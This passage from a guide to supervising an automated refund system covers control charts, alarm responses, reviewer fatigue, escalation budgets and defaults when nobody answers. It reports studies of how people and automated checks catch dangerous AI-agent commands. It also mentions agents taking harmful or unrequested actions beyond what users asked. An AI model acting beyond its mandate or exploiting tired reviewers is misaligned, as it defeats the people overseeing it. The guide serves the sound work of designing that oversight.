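An ordinary control chart treats each day separately, so a week with four or five errors every day raises no alarm. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess. If $x_i$ is the number of errors on day $i$, the running total is

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - k)$$

The total starts at zero and never falls below it, so good days cannot build up credit against later bad ones. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit $h$. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends placing the reference value $k$ halfway between the normal level and the level the chart should detect. This choice is optimal for measurements that follow a normal curve and a good approximation for error counts. The refund company expects two errors on a normal day and wants to detect four, so it sets $k$ at 3. With a limit of 6, one week might look like this:

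| Day | Errors in 200 | Change in total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | +3 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | +1 | 6 (alarm) |

No single day reached seven errors, so the ordinary chart would have raised no alarm. The two methods compare as follows:

| Error rate | Ordinary chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (false alarm) | every 233 days | about every 435 days |
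| 1.5% | after 31 days | after 20 days |
| 2% | after 9 days | after 6 days |

CUSUM is therefore faster and less prone to false alarms here. SAS's *XCHART Statement* quotes an even more favourable finding from 1976, that a cumulative-sum chart detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as an ordinary chart. But if a system suddenly starts getting a tenth of its decisions wrong, both charts will almost certainly raise the alarm at the first audit.

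Audits also take time, because the company may learn of a wrong refusal only when the customer complains two weeks later. Before it knows which decisions were wrong, the company can chart the number of claims per product, the average confidence score, the share of refusals and the share of requests with missing data. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) identifies three changes to watch in AI agents: the information they store or retrieve, the tools they use, and their environment or workload. A change in inputs is weaker evidence that the system is getting worse than a higher error rate is, since a holiday can double the number of claims without making any decision worse.

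A change in the auditors can also set off an alarm. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose accuracy on normal mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If the refund company moves its audits from the start of the day to the end, the chart may show a change even though the system has not changed. Some of the audited cases should therefore go to a second auditor.

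### Choosing limits before deployment

The company should start from the number of false alarms it can handle. For the case trigger, it can run the detector on several months of normal requests and sort the scores. If staff can review 20 false alerts a day, it can set the limit at the score that only 0.2% of normal requests exceed. Zhang and colleagues set their limit in a similar way, without using any faulty runs. The sample should include a holiday and a product launch, or the first busy week will produce more alerts than staff can review.

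The system trigger needs a normal error rate estimated from enough data. If 4,000 audited decisions contain 40 errors, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 1.4%. At a true rate of 1.3%, the ordinary chart would raise a false alarm about every 61 days instead of every 233. A company with a contractual error limit can use that limit as its standard instead of the observed rate.

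Old requests may not resemble current ones, and staff rather than the AI system may have decided them. Shadow running helps with both problems. For a few weeks, the system and staff both decide live requests, but only the staff's decisions take effect. The company then has current scores and errors for the system it is about to deploy.

Neither past data nor shadow running may contain the failures that the triggers should catch, so the company also has to simulate some. It could:

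- replay the forty blender claims among a day's ordinary requests
- delete the delivery records from 50 requests
- make the system report a refund that the ledger does not contain
- change 1% of correct decisions into wrong ones and count the days until the chart raises an alarm

Simulated faults test the triggers only against problems that someone has imagined. The tests by Feng and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which one team sets the limits and another then tests them with kinds of fault that the first team has not seen.

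More charts catch more kinds of failure but also raise more false alarms. If the company keeps five charts, one each for payments, refusals and three product groups, and each gives a false alarm every 233 days, it can expect a false alarm about every 47 days. It can accept this or set each limit higher, which would delay real alarms.

### What the alarm must do

An alarm that only sends an email leaves the system making the same errors until someone reads it. *Beyond Component Testing* calls for monitors that specify which response each pattern should set off, such as blocking an action, undoing it, reducing what the system may do or escalating. The refund company might write:

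| Signal | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| Inputs have changed but audits are normal | Audit 400 decisions a day instead of 200 |
| The running total reaches 6 | Escalate every request scored below 99%, instead of 97% |
| Errors are concentrated in one action class | Hold all actions of that class for a person |
| An audit finds 15 errors, or ten messages in an hour conflict with the ledger | Stop the system |

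Escalating more cases is the mildest way to reduce errors. In the earlier sample, 65 of 1,000 requests scored between 97% and 99%, so raising the threshold from 97% to 99% would add about 650 cases and 43 hours of review a day. The extra review helps only if the scores still separate right decisions from wrong ones. The scores from Yu and colleagues' river system largely failed to do this at other stations. The company should therefore check on the first day whether the extra cases contain the extra errors. If they don't, it should pause the affected class of actions.

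The limit for stopping the system should be high enough that ordinary variation will not reach it. An audit of 200 decisions would almost never find fifteen or more errors if the error rate were 2%, but would do so about nine times in ten if the rate were 10%. The EDPS wants systems to have guardrails that halt or modify a system's actions in conditions it cannot handle. Such a stop should take effect automatically, since a manager who has to approve it may be asleep or may hesitate for fear of a backlog.

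Stopping the refund system leaves up to 10,000 requests a day without a decision, and the company does not have 80 spare employees to take over. So the rule must specify what happens to those requests. The company could hold the money, tell customers to expect a delay and have its officers handle urgent claims first.

A named person should have to record the cause and the repair before the system restarts and the running total goes back to zero. If the repair replaces the model, the old limits may no longer fit. Naagarajan and Streif found that their reference data was no longer valid after a change of agent, so the new system needs its own shadow run before it decides any refunds.

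## How many cases reviewers can handle before attention fails

Every trigger draws on the same reviewers' time, and the refund company has so far assumed that reviewers catch 60% of errors however many cases they see. Suppose it has 35 reviewer-hours a day. It can escalate the 500 most doubtful requests, which contain 150 of the day's 300 errors, and spend about 4 minutes on each. Or it can escalate 3,000 requests, which contain 270 errors, and spend 42 seconds on each. If reviewers catch 60% of errors at 4 minutes per request but only 20% at 42 seconds, they stop 90 errors a day with the shorter queue and 54 with the longer one.

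The 20% is an assumption. The longer queue would do better if reviewers caught more than a third of the errors in it, so the company needs to know how steeply the catch rate falls. Research gives no general limit. In one study, the catch rate fell by more than two thirds after about 50 requests. In another, experts examined 200 cases in a row without missing more than they did at the start.

### Why a longer queue lowers the catch rate

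Reviewers with less time check less. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 pop-up alerts. That averages less than five seconds per alert, which is enough time to close a window but not to look anything up. In 42 seconds, a refunds officer could read the customer's message but probably not compare the photos with the delivery record.

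Attention can also decline with time on a task, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, trace the idea to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. In later experiments, Royal Air Force observers spent two hours watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and began to miss more of them after half an hour.

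Rare errors are easier to miss than common ones. According to one model of visual search, people looking for something rare can still recognise it, but they stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report it. In the refund company's shorter queue, 30% of cases are wrong, compared with 9% in the longer one.

A reviewer who has approved 50 harmless requests will assume that the next one is harmless too, and will usually be right. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

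### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people review Claude Code's requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no real effect.

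Testers caught the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated check used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Both blocked 137, and neither blocked 110.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain only part of the poor result, because the testers missed most dangerous commands even near the start, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them good reviewers.

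The testers had no project of their own to protect, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. That would make them less careful than usual, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to make the swap. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, part of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

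Anthropic was also using the comparison to justify its switch to auto mode. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. That concern is largely resolved by Anthropic's separate test, in which the check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. These weaknesses don't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but a refunds officer who can look up an order may do much better than the testers did.

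In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The contrast suggests that people think harder about one substantial request than about a long series of small ones. However, most prompts concern harmless commands that deserve approval, so the high approval rate does not prove inattention. Users may also reject a plan that contains no error because they want the work done differently.

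Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The sessions were real work, but they were not a random sample, and an AI model graded the harm. Differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

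Too many prompts can also lead people to turn review off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about coding agents. In 80 of them, users had enabled automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

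### Alerts in hospitals and security centres

Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

An override can be the right decision, such as when the doctor already knows about the interaction and is monitoring the patient. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across the studies, and only five studies measured what happened to patients. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue. It recommends looking for a significant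 and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The refund company would therefore track its catch rate over time, because a high approval rate alone could mean either that the system is good or that the reviewers are tired.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined which kind of volume matters, using records from 112 primary-care clinicians that included nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per patient visit. They were a further 10% less likely to accept one with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

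Ancker and colleagues found evidence that clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received more alerts per visit or more repeats, but not when they simply had a heavier workload. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. A refund company could apply this by combining all the triggers on one request into a single escalation. Once an officer has settled a question about an order, the same trigger should not send it back unless something has changed.

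Security analysts face far more cases. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from one security operations centre, where software produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or between 2 and 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate business explanation.

Security analysts cope with too many alerts by suppressing whole groups of them or skimming by severity, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). These habits create blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit. The paper proposes measuring fatigue partly by the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision and by how far analysts' accuracy has fallen since the start of their shift. The refund company can measure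 both, and by tracking the share of undecided cases it could notice fatigue before anyone knows which decisions were wrong.

### Conflicting evidence from mammography

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous mammogram readings. A recall means asking a woman to return for further tests. The drop is consistent with attention declining steadily as the number of cases grows.

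Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no such decline in routine screening. They analysed 360 experts' readings of mammograms from more than a million women in England, about 1% of whom had cancer. The share of cancers the experts detected did not change noticeably over 200 consecutive cases. The overall recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because the experts recalled fewer healthy women. Their average time per case also fell, from 74 to 55 seconds.

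These experts chose when to take breaks and could look at an image for as long as they needed, whereas a radar signal disappears. They were also highly trained, and missing a cancer had real consequences. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who controlled their own pace, performance fell over time when the workload was high, but there was little evidence of decline at low or medium workloads.

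In Norwegian mammography screening too, the number of cancers that radiologists found fell slightly, by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that experts in both countries become less willing to recall a woman as they go on, but remain just as able to recognise cancer. Whether this leads to missed cancers depends on how cautious they were at the start.

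A refunds officer who specialises in reviews and sets their own pace may therefore handle many more cases than a programmer who is repeatedly interrupted by prompts. The company should set its limit by measuring its own officers' catch rate early and late in a shift, rather than copying the 50 prompts or the 200 mammograms.

### A model in which more escalation reduces safety

Turan used the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier to simulate a reviewer who tires. A language model scores the risk of each action, and every action above a chosen threshold goes to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after $\ell$ reviews is

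$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before attention begins to fall. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points per review, reaching 60% after 45 reviews and levelling off at 20% after 65.

If the system escalates too little, dangerous actions go through without review. If it escalates too much, they reach a reviewer who is too tired to stop them. Safety therefore rises at first as the system escalates more, and then falls:

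| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, harmless cases make reviewers more likely to miss dangerous ones by pushing them further down the queue. Once the queue is long enough to tire the reviewer completely, adding one harmless case at the front lowers the combined reliability of the later reviews by 0.8, counting a perfect review as 1.

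Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, and acknowledges that the rise and fall in safety follows directly from that assumption. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, so it probably understates how many dangerous actions get through. Anthropic's testers lost about 70% of their initial catch rate, close to the 80% in the model, but they started at 17% rather than 100%. The percentages in the table also depend on the choice of actions, about two thirds of which were dangerous. The model shows how extra review can reduce safety, but a company cannot use it to set its own escalation rate.

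### A method that allows for fatigue

Zhang and colleagues developed a method called FALCON, which decides whether an AI system or a person should handle each case and takes into account how many cases the person has already handled. Its fatigue curve includes a warm-up. If $\rho$ is the number of cases the person has handled so far, the chance of a correct answer is

$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{a}\right)^2 & \text{if } \rho \le a \\[2ex] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{\,k(\rho - b)}} & \text{if } \rho > a \end{cases}$$

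Accuracy starts at $w_0$, rises to about $w_{\text{peak}}$ after $a$ cases and later falls towards $w_{\text{base}}$. The decline is fastest around case $b$, and $k$ sets how sharp it is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, nears 100% after 5 cases, falls to 85% by about the 38th and approaches 70% if the reviewer continues.

Training works like this:

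1. Draw a sequence of 100 or 200 images and a random fatigue curve, and set the person's workload counter to zero.
2. Show the decision program each image and the current count, and let it assign the image to the AI or the person.
3. If it chooses the person, add one to the counter and simulate an answer whose chance of being right comes from the curve. If it chooses the AI, leave the counter alone.
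4. Give the program one point for each correct answer.
5. After many sequences, adjust the program towards the choices that earned more points than expected. Penalise it if it used the person too much or too little.

The program therefore learns to maximise

$$J_r - \lambda_u \max(0,\ J_c - d_u) - \lambda_l \max(0,\ d_l - J_c)$$

where $J_r$ is the number of points and $J_c$ the amount of work the person receives. The upper and lower limits on that work are $d_u$ and $d_l$. The penalty weights $\lambda_u$ and $\lambda_l$ grow during training while the program breaks the corresponding limit. If an organisation wants people to handle about 60% of cases, for example, it can set the limits at 55% and 65%.

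On a standard set of everyday images, Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that ignore fatigue, averaging accuracy over different divisions of work between the person and the AI. FALCON beat the best alternative by 0.8 percentage points when the simulated person stayed accurate throughout, by 3.8 points with normal fatigue, and by 5.0 with rapid fatigue. These figures are for versions trained on the same fatigue pattern as the test.

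All the people in these tests were simulated. Even when Zhang and colleagues used the mammography curve, they applied it to simulated answers about images of colon tissue. The method also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session. It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain with real reviewers.

The refund company can use the workload counter without training a program. If measurements show that an officer's catch rate falls after 60 cases, the software can send later cases to a fresh colleague. FALCON gives more cases to the AI when its simulated person is tired, but the company should not do that with "ask first" actions.

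### An escalation budget

An escalation budget is the number of cases that reviewers can examine properly in a day. With $H$ reviewer-hours and $m$ minutes per case, it is

$$N = \frac{60H}{m}$$

Thirty-five hours of review at 4.2 minutes per case allows 500 cases a day. The company should compare this limit with the combined output of all its triggers, because each trigger may fit within it separately. Its "ask first" classes produce 150 cases a day. If anomaly triggers produce another 100, there is room for 250 requests with low confidence scores. The 99.5% threshold from the earlier guarantee would escalate 2,500 requests, five times the limit. To keep that guarantee, the company would have to hire more reviewers or improve the system.

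The budget also needs room for busy periods. If the triggers fill all 500 places on an ordinary day, a holiday week that doubles requests will leave reviewers with half the time per case. The company can plan extra shifts or keep the normal load well below 500. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention. Rotation would also stop one officer from receiving most of the difficult cases.

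Under the earlier cost rule, a person reviews a case if the review is worth more than it costs. When reviewers' time is short, the company also has to rank cases by how much a review saves per minute. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors. Reviewing a muddled 60-euro claim with a score of 55% then saves 16.20 euros on average, and reviewing a 400-euro furniture claim with a score of 90% saves 24 euros. But if the first review takes 4 minutes and the second takes 12, the first saves twice as much per minute, so reviewers should take the muddled claim first. Wrongly overturned decisions would reduce both figures. The company should reserve time for actions that always need a person, then rank only the cases that could fill the remaining places.

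Removing low-value alerts can free a lot of attention. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that 52,146 reminder-level alerts at one hospital stopped only 517 prescriptions, or 1%. Warning-level alerts stopped 54% and mandatory ones 97%. The levels differed in how serious the problem was and how forcefully the software intervened, so attention alone does not explain the gap. But if an alert almost never changes anything, a company should consider logging the event instead of interrupting someone.

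Reviewers can handle more cases by approving whole plans instead of individual steps. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a blender and the system prepares 300 refunds. Reviewing them one by one would take 20 hours. An officer could instead spend 20 minutes checking the recall notice, the list of orders and the maximum total, then approve the whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of changes give people the most information, but most products present a raw command on a single line for approval.

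Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. The plan is useful only if something enforces it, so the refund software should block any refund that is for an order not on the approved list or that would take the total above the maximum.

Software can settle some cases before they reach the queue, as in the earlier delivery-record check. In Anthropic's study, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers had caught only 6 of those. Adding a reviewer like them after the check would help very little. Even with a smaller queue, reviewers need enough time and information to find what the check missed.

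Automated filters also need maintenance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* distinguishes sorting a rule's alerts from narrowing the rule itself, which is permanent. If the refund company stops escalating claims for a product because last month's were harmless, it should give that exception an expiry date.

### Whether fewer requests mean fewer catches

An obvious objection to a budget is that a reviewer cannot stop an error that never arrives. The shorter refund queue leaves out 120 errors that the longer one contains. It does better only because the company has a fixed number of hours and, in the example, the catch rate falls sharply when reviewers hurry. With more staff, the longer queue could be the better choice:

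| Arrangement | Hours | Errors stopped | Loss avoided | Cost of review | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cases, 60% caught | 35 | 90 | €18,000 | €2,100 | €15,900 |
| 3,000 cases, 20% caught | 35 | 54 | €10,800 | €2,100 | €8,700 |
| 3,000 cases, 60% caught | 210 | 162 | €32,400 | €12,600 | €19,800 |

The extra staff bring in another 3,900 euros a day, provided that reviewers still catch 60% of errors when these are rarer and leave correct decisions alone. The longer queue contains 2,380 more correct decisions, and if each wrongful change costs 200 euros, overturning 20 of them would cancel the gain. The case for hiring is stronger when errors are much more serious than a mistaken refund.

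An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives the objection some support. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model had referred to them, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

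| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| AI model chose what to refer | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower among people who wrote rules than among those who reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). Giving the second group eight fewer prompts did not make them more careful either.

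The third group's poor result came mainly from people approving unrequested actions, rather than from missing prompts. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in that group, people approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. When asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The two figures are not fully comparable, because people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, so assignment was not fully random.

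The session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show what happens after hundreds of requests. It does show that giving people fewer prompts is not enough to make them review well. Where the refund company already knows the answer, it should decide by rule instead of asking an officer each time. For the remaining cases, it can send the same officers 500, 1,000 and 2,000 escalations a day and compare how many errors they stop.

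## Giving the reviewer time, information and a safe default

An officer with 40 seconds, a one-line summary and a manager who dislikes refusals will probably approve the laptop claim, however well the company chose its threshold. The rule therefore also has to specify how long the reviewer has, what happens if nobody answers, what the reviewer sees and whether a refusal will stand.

### How long the reviewer gets

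A deadline must leave time for a competent judgement and still fall before the harm occurs. For a case that waits in a queue, this means

$$t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{review}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where $t_{\text{act}}$ is the time needed to carry out the decision. Suppose the refund company sends its payments to the bank at 17:00 and can withdraw one until then. If an alert about a payment comes at 16:30, the check takes 10 minutes and the withdrawal takes 5, the case can wait in the queue for at most 15 minutes. If the system is already holding the money, the harm to consider is the harm from delay.

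Automated driving offers a precise precedent. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that steer and control their own speed within a lane, at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The manufacturer has to declare beforehand which types of situation will make the car ask the driver to take over. The request works like this:

1. The car shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, and suspends any film or game on its built-in screens.
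2. It keeps driving while it waits for the driver. It may slow down but normally does not stop.
3. After 4 seconds at the latest, it makes the warning stronger.
4. If the driver still has not responded, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", 10 seconds after the request at the earliest. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally no harder than 4 m/s².
5. The system switches off, and the car stays where it is until the driver moves it.

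After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must request a takeover early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car that holds its speed for 10 seconds travels 361 metres and needs another 163 metres to stop, so it must make the request at least 524 metres ahead. The refund company should also work backwards from when the harm would occur and request review early enough to leave time for the default.

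The car also checks that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a head movement. Otherwise it warns the driver, and it requests a takeover if the warning goes on for 15 seconds. Similarly, the refund software should confirm that an officer is on shift before it assigns a case, and pass the case to a deputy if the officer doesn't open it.

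UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has since approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exclude lane-keeping systems approved under those regulations from Regulation No. 157.

### What takeover times show

Most drivers need less than ten seconds to take back control of a vehicle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers do this. It cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after the request to make their first deliberate steering or braking input. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

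A few drivers take much longer than average to take over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. Some of those drivers would have missed a 10-second deadline, but under UN Regulation No. 157 the car would have stopped safely. A deadline therefore doesn't have to be long enough for the slowest person if there is a safe default.

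A quick response can be a poor one. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7. Another study it cites found that drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Liang and colleagues recommend adding a buffer to the expected takeover time. In the studies they compared, the suggested deadlines left an average buffer of 6 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They also warn against very long deadlines, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm.

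Danger can continue after the person takes over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when its driving assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the car came within fewer seconds of a collision in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. The takeovers may not have caused the danger, since drivers often step in because a gap is already closing, but an organisation should still keep other protections running during a handover. Regulation No. 157 requires automatic emergency braking to stay available after the driver takes over. Similarly, the refund system should hold the money until an officer decides the case, not just until the officer opens it.

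Some takeover requests come too late for anyone to respond. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left their lane.

The refund company needs its own figures, which it can get using the same method. It should time a few hundred careful reviews and look at the slow ones as well as the average. If most reviews take 4 minutes but one in twenty takes 15 because the officer has to call the warehouse, the deadline should allow for 15 minutes of work plus the wait.

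### What happens when nobody answers

There are four main choices for the default on silence:

| Default | Suits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Harm that is hard to undo, where waiting does little damage, such as a 1,400-euro refund | Honest customers wait, and the backlog remains |
| Refuse | Actions that someone can easily request again, such as a purchase order | Good requests fail and people have to start again |
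| Take a reversible step | Cases where both acting and waiting could do harm, such as a suspected account theft | Someone has to undo the step if the suspicion was wrong |
| Proceed | Small, correctable errors where delay would do more harm, such as a 20-euro refund | Nobody checks the case beforehand |

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents, includes an example rule for purchase orders of 50,000 euros or more. A manager has 600 seconds to approve, change or refuse the order, and if nobody answers, the system denies it. Besanson requires denial whenever no one can respond in time, because a system that goes ahead without an answer is left unsupervised when its reviewers are busiest. A fraudster could also exploit automatic approval by flooding the review queue.

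Denial is not always the safe choice, however. If the system proposes to lock an account that a thief seems to have taken over, denying the lock leaves the thief in control. A two-hour lock would protect the customer and be easy to lift. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* allows for such intermediate responses, including changing an action or narrowing what an agent may do. If a customer returns a laptop and a blender together and only the laptop looks suspicious, the company can refund the blender and hold the refund for the laptop.

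The company can weigh the cost of delay against the risk of error. In the queue of 500 cases, 30% are wrong, so proceeding without review would lose an average of 60 euros per case. If the company waits a day and officers then catch 60% of the errors, the expected loss falls to 24 euros per case, plus 4 for the review. Holding the case is better if a day's delay costs less than 32 euros, assuming that officers leave correct decisions alone. The cost of delay should include the cost to the customer. If a family needs a welfare payment for food, a day's delay could easily cost more than 32 euros, and a provisional payment might be best.

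A hold also needs a time limit, because a case held indefinitely is in effect refused without anyone having to justify it. The large-refund rule passes an unanswered case to the shift lead. It should also specify when the case moves on from the shift lead and when the company tells the customer about the delay.

An approval can be out of date by the time it arrives. In *Faramesh* (2026), another control system for agents, the software checks an action again under current conditions after a person approves it and before releasing it. If the customer's bank reversed the laptop payment while the case was waiting, this check would prevent a second refund. Besanson's design also rechecks any action that the reviewer has changed, which could catch the error if an officer types 14,000 euros instead of 1,400.

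### Why waiting times rise so steeply

Five hundred cases a day at 4 minutes each take about 33 hours, which nearly fills the 35 hours available from five officers who each review for 7 hours. Cases arrive at irregular intervals, and an officer who is idle at ten o'clock can't save that time for a rush at eleven. With less than 2 spare hours a day between them, the officers take a long time to clear each rush.

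Besanson uses a standard formula from queueing theory. If $\lambda$ cases arrive per hour and each of $s$ reviewers can settle $\mu$ per hour, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{s\mu - \lambda}$$

where $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy. The denominator is the team's spare capacity. At the refund company, 71.4 cases arrive per hour and the officers can settle 75, which leaves room for only 3.6 more. A new case finds everyone busy 88% of the time, and the average wait is about 15 minutes.

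| Cases a day | Share of reviewer time used | Average wait | Cases that wait more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 57% | 23 seconds | 0.1% |
| 400 | 76% | 1.6 minutes | 2.5% |
| 450 | 86% | 3.7 minutes | 11% |
| 500 | 95% | 15 minutes | 49% |
| 515 | 98% | 40 minutes | 75% |

These are long-run averages, and they assume that cases arrive independently during working hours. Waits would be longer if claims built up overnight or arrived together, as the forty blender claims did.

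With 500 cases a day, the four-hour deadline for large refunds is safe. A 10-minute deadline like the one in Besanson's example would expire for about half the cases before an officer opened them, and the default would apply to those cases. Above 525 cases a day, the queue keeps growing. With 550, it grows by 25 cases a day, and after 12 working days a new case waits four hours.

A sixth officer would cost 420 euros a day and cut the average wait at 500 cases from 15 minutes to less than 2. Letting urgent cases go first costs nothing extra. If 50 of the 500 are urgent, their average wait falls to about 47 seconds, while the wait for the other 450 rises only from 15 to 16 minutes. The company has to keep the urgent group small, because the advantage disappears if most cases count as urgent.

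Besanson also suggests telling the agent about its limits, so that it proposes fewer actions that need approval. This shortens the queue but cannot replace the rule, since the agent may misjudge whether a limit applies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long cases have been waiting. When the load is too high, the organisation can add reviewers or pause low-priority agents. The refund company should write down the waiting time at which it will take one of these steps, so that officers don't rush through a long queue.

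### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can only disagree with the system if the screen shows something that could prove it wrong. For the laptop claim, a useful screen would contain:

| Information | Laptop claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | The serial number of the laptop sold, and the serial number and photo of the machine returned | Order database and warehouse |
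| Proposed effect | 1,400 euros goes to the card used for the purchase, and the whole order is then refunded | Payment software |
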